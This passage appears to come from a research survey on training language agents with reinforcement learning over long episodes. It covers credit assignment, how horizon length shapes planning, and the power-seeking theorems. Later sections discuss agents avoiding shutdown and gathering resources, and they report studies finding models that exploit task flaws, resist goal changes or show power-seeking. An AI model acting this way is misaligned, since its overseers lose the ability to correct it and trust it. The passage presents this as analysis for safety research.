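Published limits on the length of training episodes are mostly given in turns or tokens, not hours. They can differ from the limits used in tests.

| Source and system | Limit in training | Length in testing |
|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues, Elastic Horizon | At most 50 turns | At most 50 turns |
| Zhang and colleagues, AutoCompact | 50 steps and 32,000 tokens | Context of up to 256,000 tokens in the main test |
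| Li and colleagues, CompactionRL | 64,000 or 80,000 tokens of context, with up to three compactions | The same, with up to 250 turns |
| Cursor, Composer 2 | No figure in turns or hours in the main text | 170 turns in one example |

Even the more open developers do not fully report how long their training episodes are. Cursor writes that its agent might make hundreds of tool calls on a hard task and describes a shift towards tasks that take people hours, but neither gives the length of a typical training episode. Li and colleagues report that the training of GLM-5.2, an open model with 750 billion parameters, uses their method, but they describe settings only for much smaller models.

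OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do not appear to have published a maximum episode length, in tokens, turns or hours, for training their current models. The maximum can't be inferred from how long their products can work, because a harness can keep a model going for hours by summarising and restarting, even if every training episode was much shorter. METR's time horizons don't help either, since they are based on how long tasks take humans.

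A mismatch between training and use can also affect performance. Li and colleagues trained their smaller model, GLM-4.7-Flash, in episodes without compaction. Training raised its success rate on SWE-bench Verified from 47.3% to 52.5% when the test didn't use compaction either, but lowered it slightly, from 50.5% to 48.2%, when the test did.

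## What one reward at the end of a long episode teaches

Many of the methods described so far compare several attempts at the same task by group-relative policy optimisation (GRPO), the algorithm that also trained R1-Zero. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *RAGEN*, a study of agents trained mostly on small games, give the advantage of attempt $i$ in a group of $n$ as

$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \bar{r}}{\mathrm{SD}}$$

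where $r_i$ is the attempt's score, $\bar{r}$ is the group's mean score and SD is the standard deviation of the group's scores. Every token the model wrote in that attempt gets this same advantage, which takes the place of $\hat{Q} - b_t$ in the policy gradient.

### A group of four attempts

Suppose an agent in a simulated house has to heat an apple and put it in the fridge. It makes four attempts, and one succeeds. The mean score is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, which gives these advantages:

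| Attempt | What the agent did | Score | Advantage of every token |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Took the apple, opened an empty drawer, heated the apple, put it in the fridge | 1 | +1.73 |
| B | Took the apple, heated it, left it on the table | 0 | −0.58 |
| C | Took the apple, put it in the fridge cold | 0 | −0.58 |
| D | Took an egg, heated it, put it in the fridge | 0 | −0.58 |

Taking the apple was necessary, but it also happened in two failed attempts, so its advantages add up to only +0.58. Heating the apple gets +1.15. Opening the empty drawer gets +1.73, the most of any action, because it happened only in the successful attempt. If the agent had also dropped the apple on the way and gone back for it, training would have reinforced that too.

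Over many groups, these errors tend to cancel. If opening the drawer makes no difference, it will appear in failures as well as successes, and its average push will be close to zero. An action that lowers the chance of success will get a negative push on average. GRPO therefore doesn't systematically favour useless steps, but distinguishing them from useful ones takes many attempts. No number of attempts will teach the agent to avoid harm that the grader never checks, such as leaving the microwave running.

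*Explore More, Drift Less* (2026), a paper on training agents with outcome rewards alone, shows that a lone success in a group of $n$ attempts gets an advantage of $\sqrt{n-1}$, while each failure gets $-1/\sqrt{n-1}$. With 16 attempts, these are +3.87 and −0.26. On hard tasks, where successes are rare, much of the update therefore comes from whatever the agent happened to do in one lucky run.

### How quickly successes thin out

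If an agent gets each step right 90% of the time and has to get every step right, its chance of finishing a task of $T$ steps is $0.9^T$.

| Steps | Chance that one attempt succeeds | Chance that a group of 16 contains a success |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 35% | 99.9% |
| 30 | 4% | 50% |
| 50 | 0.5% | 8% |

A group in which all 16 attempts fail teaches the model nothing, and neither does one in which all 16 succeed, because every advantage is then zero. With a success rate of $p$ per attempt, the chance of a group with both outcomes is

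$$P = 1 - p^n - (1-p)^n$$

The agent needs four attempts at the 10-step task and about 312 at the 50-step task to have an 80% chance of at least one success.

These figures assume that every step is necessary, that each has the same chance of success regardless of earlier steps, and that the agent can't repair a mistake. Small changes in reliability also have a large effect. At 98% per step, the agent finishes 36% of 50-step tasks, which is about its success rate on 10-step tasks at 90% per step.

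Real tasks can be harder than the formula implies. Motwani, Ivanova and colleagues (2025), in *H1*, chained grade-school maths problems so that the answer to one supplied a number in the next. Their 3-billion-parameter model solved 82.8% of single problems. If errors were independent, it would solve 68.5% of chains of two and 56.8% of chains of three, but it solved only 35.1% and 20.1%. They conclude that carrying results forward is a skill in its own right, and write the chance of still being correct after step $j$ as

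$$s_j = p\,\sigma_j\,s_{j-1}$$

where $p$ is the accuracy on a single problem and $\sigma_j$ is the reliability of keeping track at that step. On chains of two, the shortfall corresponds to a tracking reliability of about one half. Inserting an earlier answer can also make a problem odder than the original, so the length of the chain may not explain the whole shortfall.

Tasks can also be easier than the formula implies, because many agents can recover. The web agent in the recipe task couldn't close a pop-up, but it still succeeded by opening another page.

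### Why noise tends to grow with length

Even when a group contains successes, the advantage of an early action depends on everything the agent does afterwards. A correct search at turn 3 gets a positive advantage if the agent reads the results properly and a negative one if it misreads them.

GRPO makes this worse in long episodes by using one baseline throughout. In *From Outcomes to Actions*, Jiang and colleagues point out that an agent's chance of success can change sharply within an episode. Suppose it starts at 25% and rises to 80% after a good search. If the agent then succeeds, it has done only slightly better than expected, but GRPO still compares its score of 1 with 0.25. In the simplified form without division by the standard deviation, each later action gets an advantage of +0.75 instead of +0.20. Training therefore makes most actions after the search more likely, whether or not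 they were good, and these increases cancel out only when the model has sampled enough alternatives.

Jiang and colleagues measured this mismatch in a search task and found that it could grow as they allowed more turns. They also found that GRPO became unstable with longer interactions, and that reward sometimes collapsed suddenly. PPO, an older algorithm that trains a second model to estimate the chance of success at each point, stayed stable but learned more slowly.

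They write that the variance of the return can grow exponentially with the horizon. This isn't literally true for a pass/fail score, whose variance is $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the success rate, and never exceeds 0.25. But the ratio of the variance to the squared mean can grow exponentially. This ratio is $(1-p)/p$, which is about 1.9 for the 10-step task above and 193 for the 50-step task. The update also sums one random term per action, so its variance tends to grow with the number of actions even if the success rate stays the same.

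But an episode's length alone doesn't determine how much more training is needed. Doubling the number of steps that must all go right squares the chance of success, which lowers it from 35% to 12% in the example. If an episode has twice as many turns only because the agent has to wait for a slow program, the chance of success hardly changes.

Hilton, Tang and Schulman (2023), in *Scaling laws for single-agent reinforcement learning*, studied the effect of horizon in a toy environment based on recognising handwritten digits. They fitted a power law relating the best model size to the compute budget, and found that a longer horizon mostly changed the law's coefficient and left its exponent about the same. This suggests that a longer horizon can change the compute needed by some factor without changing how quickly the best model size grows with the budget. The factor doesn't carry over to language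 agents, because recognising digits doesn't involve anything like fifty steps that must all succeed.

### How much one verdict can teach

The philosopher Toby Ord makes a related argument in *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025). In pretraining, a model gets feedback on every token it predicts. In reinforcement learning with a pass/fail reward, it gets at most one bit of information per episode, however long the episode lasts. Ord estimates that the move to reinforcement learning cut the information a model can learn per hour of training by a factor of 1,000 to 1,000,000.

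A pass/fail verdict carries at most one bit of information, and it carries that much only when half the attempts succeed. In the example with 90% reliability per step, a verdict carries about 0.93 bits at 10 steps and 0.05 bits at 50. Longer episodes can therefore reduce the information per token, both because each verdict requires more tokens and because it carries less information.

The main reply is that some bits are more useful than others. Much of what a model learns in pretraining concerns wording and facts that a given task never requires, whereas the reward depends directly on whether the agent's behaviour worked. In the main training run in *Explore More, Drift Less*, the agent's success rate rose from 22.8% to 79.5% over 259,200 attempts and 3.47 billion tokens. The verdicts on those attempts contained at most 259,200 bits, or about 32 kilobytes. This was enough only because the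 model already knew a great deal, including how to write code, so the verdicts were mostly needed to select among things it could already do.

Ord's limit is therefore a good reason to expect training on long episodes to take a lot of compute. It doesn't show that such episodes teach little of value, and it applies less strictly to training that scores intermediate steps.

### Lost and cancelled signals in household tasks

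Wang, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Milestone-Guided Policy Learning for Long-Horizon Language Agents*, measured these problems in ALFWorld, a text simulation of household tasks like the one with the apple. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model with GRPO and tracked the learning signal.

Fewer than 27% of attempts succeeded during training. Another 39% to 47% reached at least one milestone, such as picking up the right object, but then failed and got the same zero reward as attempts that achieved nothing. Under GRPO, a failed attempt still gets a negative advantage if another attempt in its group succeeds. Only groups in which every attempt has the same score give no learning signal. Wang and colleagues therefore overstate the loss when they say that more than 73% of attempts gave no signal.

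They also looked at cases where the agent took the same action in the same situation in different attempts. At the peak, more than 40% of actions got a positive advantage in one attempt and a negative one in another, and less than 20% of the signal remained after these opposing advantages cancelled out. Some cancellation is correct, since training should make an action that makes no difference neither more nor less likely. But when so little signal remains for useful actions too, training needs many more attempts to find them.

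Their own method, BEACON, gives credit for reaching milestones. They sorted the tasks by the length of the shortest solution and compared success rates:

| Shortest solution | GRPO, 1.5B model | BEACON, 1.5B model | GRPO, 7B model | BEACON, 7B model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 4 steps | 76.7% | 96.8% | 84.1% | 95.1% |
| 5 to 7 steps | 73.9% | 87.0% | 79.7% | 94.9% |
| 8 steps or more | 53.5% | 92.9% | 64.7% | 90.0% |

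BEACON's gain over GRPO is largest on the longest tasks for both models, though even these tasks are very short by current standards. With the smaller model, the relative gain doesn't rise steadily with length, going from 26% on short tasks to 18% on medium ones and 74% on long ones. Longer household tasks may also be harder in other ways, so GRPO's drop from 76.7% to 53.5% may not be due to length alone. Still, the large gain from changing only the training method suggests that poor credit assignment caused much of the drop.

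### The echo trap

In the RAGEN experiments, repeated training on an agent's own attempts narrowed its behaviour. Wang and colleagues trained 0.5-billion-parameter models on three small games and a 3-billion-parameter model on a simulated online shop, with at most five turns per episode. In several games, the agent improved at first and then collapsed. Its reasoning, which had been varied, came to repeat the same few phrases, a pattern they call the echo trap.

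The variation in rewards often fell before the average reward collapsed. In one game, the variation dropped at step 40 and the average reward collapsed around step 90. This fits the GRPO formula, which compares the rewards of different attempts and has nothing to compare when they are all alike. Training only on the tasks with the most varied outcomes helped. In the same game, dropping the least varied quarter of tasks delayed the collapse from step 100 to step 140, and dropping the least varied half prevented it.

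Episode length doesn't explain all of this. One of the games that collapsed, a choice between two gambles, lasts a single turn. The multi-turn shop didn't collapse, perhaps because the model started with a high success rate there.

The agents' reasoning also shrank. In Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle in which some mistakes are permanent, its average length fell from 307 tokens to 90 over 200 training steps. A version trained without reasoning did about as well, scoring 20.7% against 21.5% with reasoning, and did better when the puzzle used unfamiliar symbols. The agents sometimes wrote incoherent reasoning and still earned high rewards. Wang and colleagues suggest that when the reward is delayed, sound reasoning and lucky trial and error often earn the same reward.

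R1-Zero's reasoning grew longer under the same kind of reward, because longer reasoning raised its score on hard maths problems. In Sokoban, the tiny model apparently couldn't reason well enough for thinking ahead to help, even though the task seems suited to it. An outcome reward strengthens planning only if the model already plans often enough for the reward to reinforce it, and well enough that planning makes success more likely.

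### Remedies

A curriculum makes early successes more common without changing the reward. Motwani and colleagues trained their model on single maths problems, then on chains of two problems, and so on up to five, rewarding only the final answer. Accuracy rose from 6.7% to 18.8% on chains of four and from 3.6% to 9.8% on chains of five. Neither training only on chains of five nor training on a random mix of lengths with the same compute improved accuracy on long chains.

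The model made most of its progress on chains of five before training on any, reaching 9.2% accuracy after training on chains of up to four. Each stage made the model succeed often enough at the next length for training to reinforce those successes. This is good evidence for starting with short tasks, but the task was pure reasoning, with no environment to act in.

**Milestones** add rewards along the way. BEACON splits an episode whenever the environment shows that the agent has reached a subgoal, such as heating the object. An action $d$ steps before the milestone gets $0.95^d$ of the milestone's reward, so an action 20 steps earlier gets about 36%. BEACON also compares the agent's progress towards a milestone only with other attempts that reached the same milestone, so a good start keeps some credit even if the agent fails later.

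Rewarding milestones assumes that once the agent reaches one, how it got there hardly matters. That is reasonable for picking up an apple, but not if the agent could have saved itself work later by noting where the plates were on the way. BEACON credits such preparation only through the final reward, which it keeps as a second term. Milestone rewards can therefore improve success on long tasks while weakening the incentive to prepare for later stages. MONA deliberately removes that incentive by rewarding each step according to an overseer's approval instead of the step's later results.

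**Hindsight** methods evaluate actions after the result is known. Jiang and colleagues compare the actions in successful attempts with those in all attempts. They convert each action and its context into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, so that two differently worded searches for the same fact count as similar. This lets the method reduce noise by pooling evidence from many attempts. But it still learns from what accompanies success. Two similar-looking commands can also have very different effects, such as when one deletes the wrong file.

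**Learned critics** are models that predict the chance of success from each point in an episode. An action gets credit for how much it changes the prediction. If a search raises the predicted chance from 25% to 80%, it gets +0.55. If a later mistake ruins the attempt, the mistake gets −0.80 and the search keeps its +0.55.

This works only if the predictions are accurate. *FOCUS* (Jiang, Jurayj and colleagues, 2026) corrects the critic's predictions by running the agent several more times from points where they are likely to be wrong. If the critic predicts an 80% chance of success and three extra attempts all fail, the estimate falls to 20%.

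With a 9-billion-parameter model and a similar budget for generating text, FOCUS scored 55.4% on a search benchmark, compared with 48.2% for GRPO. The 90% confidence interval for the gain runs from 2.4 to 12.1 points. On legal reasoning, the gain was 4.1 points with this model and 2.0 points with a 27-billion-parameter model, where the interval included zero. Assigning credit more finely doesn't always help. VinePPO, which estimates the chance of success from extra attempts instead of a critic, did worse than GRPO on both benchmarks with the 9-billion-parameter model. In the ALFWorld study, PPO, which has a critic, did worse than GRPO on long tasks with the smaller model and better with the larger one.

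Restarting an episode from an earlier point provides evidence that a record of the episode can't. Zhang proves that a text log may not even show whether an action helped or hurt. Suppose an agent clears a cache in half its attempts, for reasons the log doesn't record, and succeeds in every attempt. The attempts in which it cleared the cache might have failed otherwise. Or clearing the cache may have been unnecessary in those attempts and would have made the others fail. Both explanations fit the same log, and only restoring the same situation and trying both actions can distinguish them.

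### The case for outcome reward alone

*Explore More, Drift Less* argues that these remedies are often unnecessary. It attributes the poor results of outcome-only training to too few attempts per task and to updates that gradually narrow the agent's behaviour. For a task with a 5% success rate, a group of 8 attempts has a 34% chance of including both a success and a failure, while a group of 32 has an 81% chance.

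The paper's method, CANOPY, uses groups of 32 and keeps the hardest tasks in training. It makes only one update per batch of attempts and uses a small penalty to keep the model close to its starting point. The reward is 1 if the agent passes every test and 0 otherwise. The researchers trained Qwen3-14B, an open model with 14 billion parameters, on 90 tasks from AppWorld, the simulation of everyday apps. Episodes could last up to 50 turns and averaged 42.5 over training.

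The headline result is a success rate of 86.9% on AppWorld's standard test, the highest on the public leaderboard in February 2026. It comes from a single run with twice as many turns as in training and almost twice as many tokens. Four runs averaged 83.2% with this larger budget and 79.5% with the training budget, while the untrained model scored 32.4% and 22.8% respectively. Based on these averages, training added 51 to 57 points, which is a very large gain.

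The explanation for the gain is less certain. Reducing the groups from 32 attempts to 8 lowered the score by 16.4 points, but it also cut the total number of attempts to a quarter. The researchers didn't test small groups with the same total, which they call the most important missing check. They also trained only one model per variant. Making two updates per batch instead of one lowered the score by 17.4 points, and removing the penalty for moving away from the starting model lowered it by 7.0. The software running the apps also mattered, as similar runs levelled off at around 47% before the researchers made it reliable.

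Partial credit for passing some of the tests lowered the score by 1.8 points, a difference the paper describes as only suggestive. This is evidence against the need for partial credit, but not against milestones or critics, because partial credit still arrives at the end and applies to the whole episode. The paper includes no runs of BEACON or FOCUS with the same model and number of attempts, so it doesn't show that better credit assignment would add nothing.

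The starting success rate of 22.8% was also favourable, because at that rate even a group of 8 attempts has an 87% chance of containing both a success and a failure. Some tasks were much harder than average, but groups in which every attempt failed had disappeared after about ten training steps. At the 0.5% success rate of the 50-step example, a group of 32 would contain a success only 15% of the time.

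The same approach raised a 9-billion-parameter model from 31.3% to 47.9% on SWE-bench Verified, with groups of 16 and a small extra penalty for producing no usable repair. Outcome reward alone can therefore train agents over dozens of turns when automatic tests are reliable and the model already succeeds sometimes. The paper limits its claim to tasks of this kind. It also shows that episodes of this length don't require detailed credit assignment if the developer can pay for enough attempts.

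### Strategies, habits and foresight

Training reinforces whole ways of working that go with success in these systems, and some of them are general. CANOPY's agent scored 67.6% on a harder AppWorld test that includes apps absent from training, so it had learned more than the solutions to its 90 training tasks. The curriculum-trained maths model kept its advantage even when each model had up to 128 attempts per problem, which suggests that outcome rewards can do more than increase how often a model produces solutions it could already find.

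An agent can work in a useful way without looking ahead. Suppose it writes down a customer's address at turn 2 and needs it at turn 40. It may have predicted that it would need the address, or it may write down every address it sees because attempts in which it did so succeeded more often. The actions and the reward are the same in both cases, so training strengthens whichever tendency was already there. The two tendencies would lead to different behavior only on tasks where writing down the address is useless or harmful, and training that never includes such tasks rewards both equally.

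## When a longer horizon makes planning and gathering resources pay

An action that lowers reward at first gets credit for its later benefits only if they arrive before the episode ends. Suppose an agent has to convert files to a new format, and its reward is the number of files it converts. It can convert one file every 4 steps by hand, or spend the first 10 steps writing a script and then convert one file every 2 steps. In an episode of $T$ steps, it converts $T/4$ files by hand or $(T-10)/2$ with the script, so the script converts more files only if the episode is longer than 20 steps.

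| Episode length | Files converted by hand | Files converted with the script |
|---|---|---|
| 12 steps | 3 | 1 |
| 20 steps | 5 | 5 |
| 40 steps | 10 | 15 |
| 100 steps | 25 | 45 |

The reward therefore favours working by hand in 12-step episodes and writing the script in 40-step episodes, although the task is the same. In general, if a tool takes $c$ steps to build and cuts the time per unit of work from $a$ steps to $b$, it pays in episodes longer than

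$$T^* = \frac{ac}{a-b}$$

A script that saved only one step per file would need more than 40 steps to pay.

With a pass/fail reward, raising the step limit without giving the agent more work can instead remove the incentive to invest. Suppose the agent earns 1 for converting 12 files and 0 otherwise, and the job takes 48 steps by hand or 34 with the script. With a limit of 40 steps, the agent can succeed only by writing the script. With a limit of 60, both methods succeed and earn the same reward, unless the reward also penalises long runs, as Cursor's does.

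### What a resource is worth as time runs out

With $n$ steps left, an agent that already has the script can convert $n/2$ files instead of $n/4$, a gain of $n/4$ files. The gain is 10 files with 40 steps left, one file with 4 steps left, and zero with no steps left.

The same holds for money, passwords or spare computing time. In an episode without discounting, the value $V_j(x)$ of being in situation $x$ at step $j$ follows the Bellman equation, which *Asymptotics of Reinforcement Learning with Neural Networks* (2019) gives in a more general form:

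$$V_j(x) = \max_a\Big[r_j(x,a) + \sum_z p(z \mid x,a)\,V_{j+1}(z)\Big], \qquad V_J(x) = r_J(x)$$

Here $r_j$ is the reward at step $j$ and $p$ is the probability that action $a$ leads to situation $z$. At the last step, $J$, only the final reward is left. If the grader ignores a resource, two situations that differ only in that resource then have the same value. The resource's value need not decline gradually, since a password that the agent needs for its last command keeps its full value until then. A resource that the grader counts, such as unspent money, is still worth something at the end.

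The best action therefore depends on the time left. The agent should write the script at the start of a 40-step episode but not at step 25, when too little time remains for the script to save the time spent writing it. Guin and Bhatnagar (2022), in *A Policy Gradient Approach for Finite Horizon Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, note that optimal policies generally vary with time when the horizon is finite. An agent needs to know how much time is left to follow such a policy, so *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* (2017) recommends giving agents the remaining time as an input when they learn time-limited tasks.

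In the standard finite-horizon model, as *On Lower Bounds for Regret in Reinforcement Learning* (2016) defines it, the environment resets after a fixed number of steps, so the script would not survive into the next episode. Whether a trained model's goal horizon could still extend past the end of the episode is a separate question.

Much of the theory assumes an endless run with discounted rewards instead of a fixed end. *Reinforcement Learning with Random Time Horizons* (2025) explains that discounting is equivalent to letting the run end at random. With a discount factor $\gamma$, the run has a chance of $1-\gamma$ of ending at each step, so it lasts $1/(1-\gamma)$ steps on average. In the file example, the script is worthwhile when $\gamma$ is above about 0.926, which means an average run of about 13 steps. The break-even point is lower than 20 because some random runs last much longer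 than average, and the script gains a lot of reward in those.

### Instrumental convergence and the power-seeking theorems

Writing the script is an instrumental subgoal, useful only for converting files. Other subgoals, such as acquiring money or staying in operation, would help with almost any goal. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's instrumental convergence thesis, stated in 2012, is that many intelligent agents are therefore likely to pursue such subgoals, whatever their final goals. In an example from the AI researcher Marvin Minsky, an agent turns the whole planet into computers to prove the Riemann hypothesis, an unsolved problem in mathematics.

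Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) proved a formal version of part of this in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*. Their model has a finite number of possible situations, called states, and the agent always knows which one it is in. Each state gives a fixed reward whenever the agent is in it, and the run never ends. The theorems are about optimal policies, which earn the highest possible return.

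They define power as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals:

$$\text{Power}(s,\gamma) = \frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}_R\big[V^*_R(s,\gamma) - R(s)\big]$$

$V^*_R$ is the best return the agent can get from state $s$ if the reward function is $R$, and the formula averages over many reward functions. It subtracts the reward for $s$ because the agent is already there and can't change that. The factor in front keeps the result finite as $\gamma$ approaches 1. If each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1, an agent stuck in a shutdown state has a power of 1/2. An agent that can choose between two states to stay in has a power of 2/3, the expected value of the higher of two draws.

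The proofs rely on symmetry. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) illustrates this using a simplified Pac-Man game with three outcomes: dying, eating a cherry or eating an apple. There are six ways to assign the values 10, 5 and 0 to these outcomes. Dying is best in two of them and surviving in the other four. In the theorems, "most reward functions" means that, for any reward function, at least as many of its rearrangements favour the action with more options as favour the other.

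Turner and colleagues prove two main results about optimal behaviour. The first holds for any discount factor. If one action leads to a copy of every option that another offers, and possibly more, then most rearrangements of the rewards favour it, provided that the two actions lead to separate parts of the environment. Few environments have the exact symmetry this requires. The second result has looser requirements but applies only when the agent maximises its average reward over an endless run, the limit as $\gamma$ approaches 1. Optimal policies then tend to end up where more long-run outcomes are available. Shutdown is a single state with no exit, so most rearrangements favour avoiding it. Turner and colleagues only conjecture, for discount factors close to 1, that agents would also accumulate resources at others' expense.

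The discount factor matters because options are useful only to an agent that counts the rewards they lead to. At $\gamma = 0$, only the next state's reward counts, so if each state's reward is drawn independently from the same distribution, entering a large room is no more likely to be optimal than entering a small one. When the agent maximises average reward over an endless run, temporary losses of reward don't matter, so spending ten steps on a script, or even ten thousand, wouldn't lower the average.

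Language-model training also usually sets $\gamma$ to 1, but its episodes end, so the theorem about endless runs doesn't apply directly. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) studies an agent that makes a finite series of choices and cares only about the final outcome, which is closer to an episode with one final score. It argues that instrumental convergence is more likely to predict what agents do if they have a chance to gain absolute or near-absolute power, but few training tasks offer that chance.

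### Objections to applying the theorems

Trained models do not follow optimal policies. Turner and colleagues acknowledged this but expected their main conclusions to generalise. Turner and Tadepalli then showed that optimality isn't necessary. Their result instead requires the decision procedure to be retargetable, which roughly means that whenever its settings lead it to choose from the smaller of two sets of outcomes, changing those settings can make it choose from the larger set. If $n$ different changes do this for every such setting, and none of the resulting settings overlap, then at least $n$ times as many settings lead to the larger set as to the smaller one.

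This broader result is less informative about motives. A procedure that picks one of the three Pac-Man outcomes at random also meets the condition, and it survives two times in three only because two of the outcomes require survival. A procedure that always chooses death isn't retargetable, so the theorem doesn't apply to it. Turner and Tadepalli expect more powerful training methods to be more retargetable, but this is speculation about future systems.

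Developers also don't choose rewards at random. Turner and colleagues note that designers usually try to specify a good reward, but that this may be hard. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues that we therefore learn little about a particular agent by counting rearrangements of its values. Suppose he can help an old lady across the street or rob her. Adding blackmail and murder to his options increases the number of ways to rearrange his values so that he prefers a crime, but it doesn't make him more likely to commit one.

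Thorstad also shows that the result depends on how one counts states. He replaces the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states that the agent can never leave. If Dreamland is large enough, the theorem implies that most reward functions favour entering it, which would seem to make a dangerous agent easy to neutralise. One could object that a sophisticated agent would treat all of Dreamland as a single outcome, but then counting states is also a poor guide to whether the agent would avoid shutdown.

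The rewards in agent training are not random. An agent rewarded for fixing a bug would lose that reward if it were shut down before finishing, but not if the episode ended afterwards. The reward can therefore favour staying in operation until the job is done, but not indefinitely.

*Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (2023) tries to avoid this objection by treating goals, rather than rewards, as random. It assumes that training gives the agent a goal drawn with equal probability from all the goals that fit the training rewards. Many of these goals match during training but differ in new situations, where the theorem implies that the agent is likely to avoid shutdown. The argument depends on these goals being equally likely, which there is good reason to doubt.

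Turner (2024), in *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong*, gives a counterexample to predicting what a network will learn by counting the possibilities consistent with its training. Researchers trained a neural network on 992 addition problems, and it learned to add. Almost every function that answers those problems correctly gets most others wrong, so someone counting functions would have predicted that the network would fail on new problems.

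Turner has since sharply criticised how people use his theorems. In *Reward is not the optimization target*, he argues that the rewards in policy-gradient training adjust a model's behaviour but don't necessarily become its goal. In the 2024 essay, he regrets the thousands of hours he spent proving power-seeking theorems and calls the counting arguments in his two papers irrelevant. But the essay explicitly excludes systems that developers deliberately train to be agentic and autonomous. His criticism weakens the theorems as evidence about language models, but it doesn't show that training on long tasks is safe.

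### Rewarding foresight, learning it and generalising it

The file example supports the claim that longer horizons reward planning ahead, but only if the task gives the agent enough work to make up for its initial effort. Arguments about long horizons often conflate this claim with two others that the example does not support: that training finds the policy that plans ahead, and that this policy has a general disposition to gather resources.

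Training may not find the better policy. In a 40-step episode, an agent that starts a script and abandons it after 5 steps has time for only 8 files, compared with 10 if it had worked by hand from the start. Early in training, abandoned scripts may therefore make the agent less likely to start one. If the agent has a 50% chance of continuing at each of the script's 10 steps, it finishes about one script in a thousand, too few for training to reinforce reliably. If the chance is 90%, it finishes about a third of them.

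Even if training with a longer horizon finds a strategy of planning or gathering resources, the agent may have learned only to write scripts for converting files. Thorstad distinguishes between a resource being useful to an agent and the agent pursuing it. Money would help him achieve many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values other things.

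An agent can keep gathering resources after they stop being useful. Thorstad describes an experiment in which researchers trained a simple agent to open chests with keys. When they put it in an environment with plenty of keys, it kept collecting keys and ignored the chests. He thinks language models are much less prone to such mistakes because they know so much about human aims. His evidence includes GPT-4o's answers that it would not behave this way, but such answers are a weak guide to what a model would do as an agent. The simple agent's habit was also specific to keys, so the experiment does not show a general drive to acquire resources.

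*The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) argues that a capable model with misaligned goals would behave well as long as it expected supervisors to penalise bad behaviour. It would then earn high rewards in training, which would reinforce its goals. This argument assumes that the model already has misaligned goals and can reason about its supervision, so it doesn't show that long episodes would create those goals.

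Evidence from current models does not show this disposition increasing steadily. In *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR*, Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson (2026) tested successive versions of OLMo-3-7B-Think, an open reasoning model, on 76 prompts about topics such as evading shutdown, copying itself and deceiving people. GPT-4o judged whether the responses showed this kind of reasoning. The share that did was 25% after imitation training and 38% after training on preferred answers. During reinforcement learning with automatically checked rewards, it reached 46% at step 200 and then fell to 12% in the final model.

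The evidence for the fall is stronger than the evidence for the peak, because another judge agreed with GPT-4o on 88% of the final model's responses but only 55% at step 200. The test also cut responses off at 1,024 tokens, which may be too few for a reasoning model to finish. The most important limitations are that the test measured only what the model wrote in reply to prompts and that the study did not vary the training horizon.

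In *SysAdmin*, Azarm and Wei (2026) put seven frontier models in charge of a simulated Linux system for 2,800 tasks in total and looked for power-seeking in their actions, including acquiring resources. After correcting for errors by the automated judge, they estimated power-seeking rates between 0% and about 5%. The test detected power-seeking every time they explicitly prompted models to do it, so the low rates are unlikely to result from an insensitive test. They found more pronounced problems with models exploiting flaws in the task and resisting changes to their goals. These results suggest that a strong general disposition to gather resources is not common in current models, but they can't show whether longer training episodes would make it more common.

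### Long episodes made of independent tasks

An episode can be very long without any of the three claims being true. Suppose the agent converts 10,000 files, but each conversion runs on a fresh copy of the computer, which deletes any script afterwards. A script still costs 10 steps and can now save only 2, so writing one never pays. The total reward is

$$R = \sum_{k=1}^{10{,}000} R_k$$

and each $R_k$ depends only on what the agent does with file $k$. The best policy for the whole episode is simply the best policy for each file. There is no reward for looking further ahead than the current file, and training therefore has no better long-range policy to find. It also has no reason to produce a disposition to gather resources for later files. If every action gets credit for the total, the other 9,999 results only add noise to the update.

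When an agent has to convert a batch of files, looking ahead matters only if something carries over from one file to the next, such as a reusable script, notes from earlier files or a shared limit on steps. Otherwise, the agent does best by maximising its chance of success on each file, even if it passes the episode only when every file is correct.

The chained maths problems from Motwani and colleagues are dependent in this way. Their theoretical model assumes that training on shorter chains can't improve the ability to keep track at later positions. If that is right, some abilities can only be learned by training on long chains of dependent steps.

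### Routines and imitation as alternatives to planning

When something does carry over, an agent can still earn as much reward by following a routine as by planning. One example is the agent that writes down every address it sees. If every episode lasts 40 steps, the agent can always start with a script. In a discussion of *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong*, one commenter suggests that this kind of reinforcement learning produces "distilled heuristics" instead of explicit reasoning about reward.

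An agent may learn the routine from imitation rather than reinforcement learning. People often write about automating repetitive work, and a language model can pick up the habit from their text. *Environments as Scaffold* (2026) notes that developers typically train agents on examples before starting reinforcement learning. If those examples include scripts, the agent may write one before it has earned any reward for doing so. *Selecting Long-Horizon Trajectories for Reliable and Efficient Terminal-Agent Training* (2026) varied the length of the trajectories that agents learned from and found that imitation can also affect persistence.

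A copied plan can still involve foresight if the agent adapts it to the situation. To test whether it does, a researcher could make the script take 30 steps to write instead of 10. In a 40-step episode, writing the script would then yield 5 files, compared with 10 by hand. An agent that plans should work by hand, while one that follows a routine would still write the script.

Training on episodes of different lengths would also make the routine less successful. Suppose half the episodes last 12 steps and half last 40, and the agent knows which kind it is in. An agent that always writes a script finishes an average of 8 files per episode, one that never does finishes 6.5, and one that writes a script only in the long episodes finishes 9. The agent might still learn a fixed rule, such as writing a script whenever more than 20 steps remain. Testing it on tools that take different numbers of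 steps to make and save different numbers of steps would reveal such a rule, because the break-even point would differ between tools.

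## Shortening the optimisation horizon to prevent multi-step reward hacking

If training credited each step only with its own immediate reward, it would never reinforce writing the script in the file example, however long the episode lasted. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) shortened the optimisation horizon in this way to stop agents from learning harmful plans. Its experiments are the most direct test so far of how the optimisation horizon affects behaviour.

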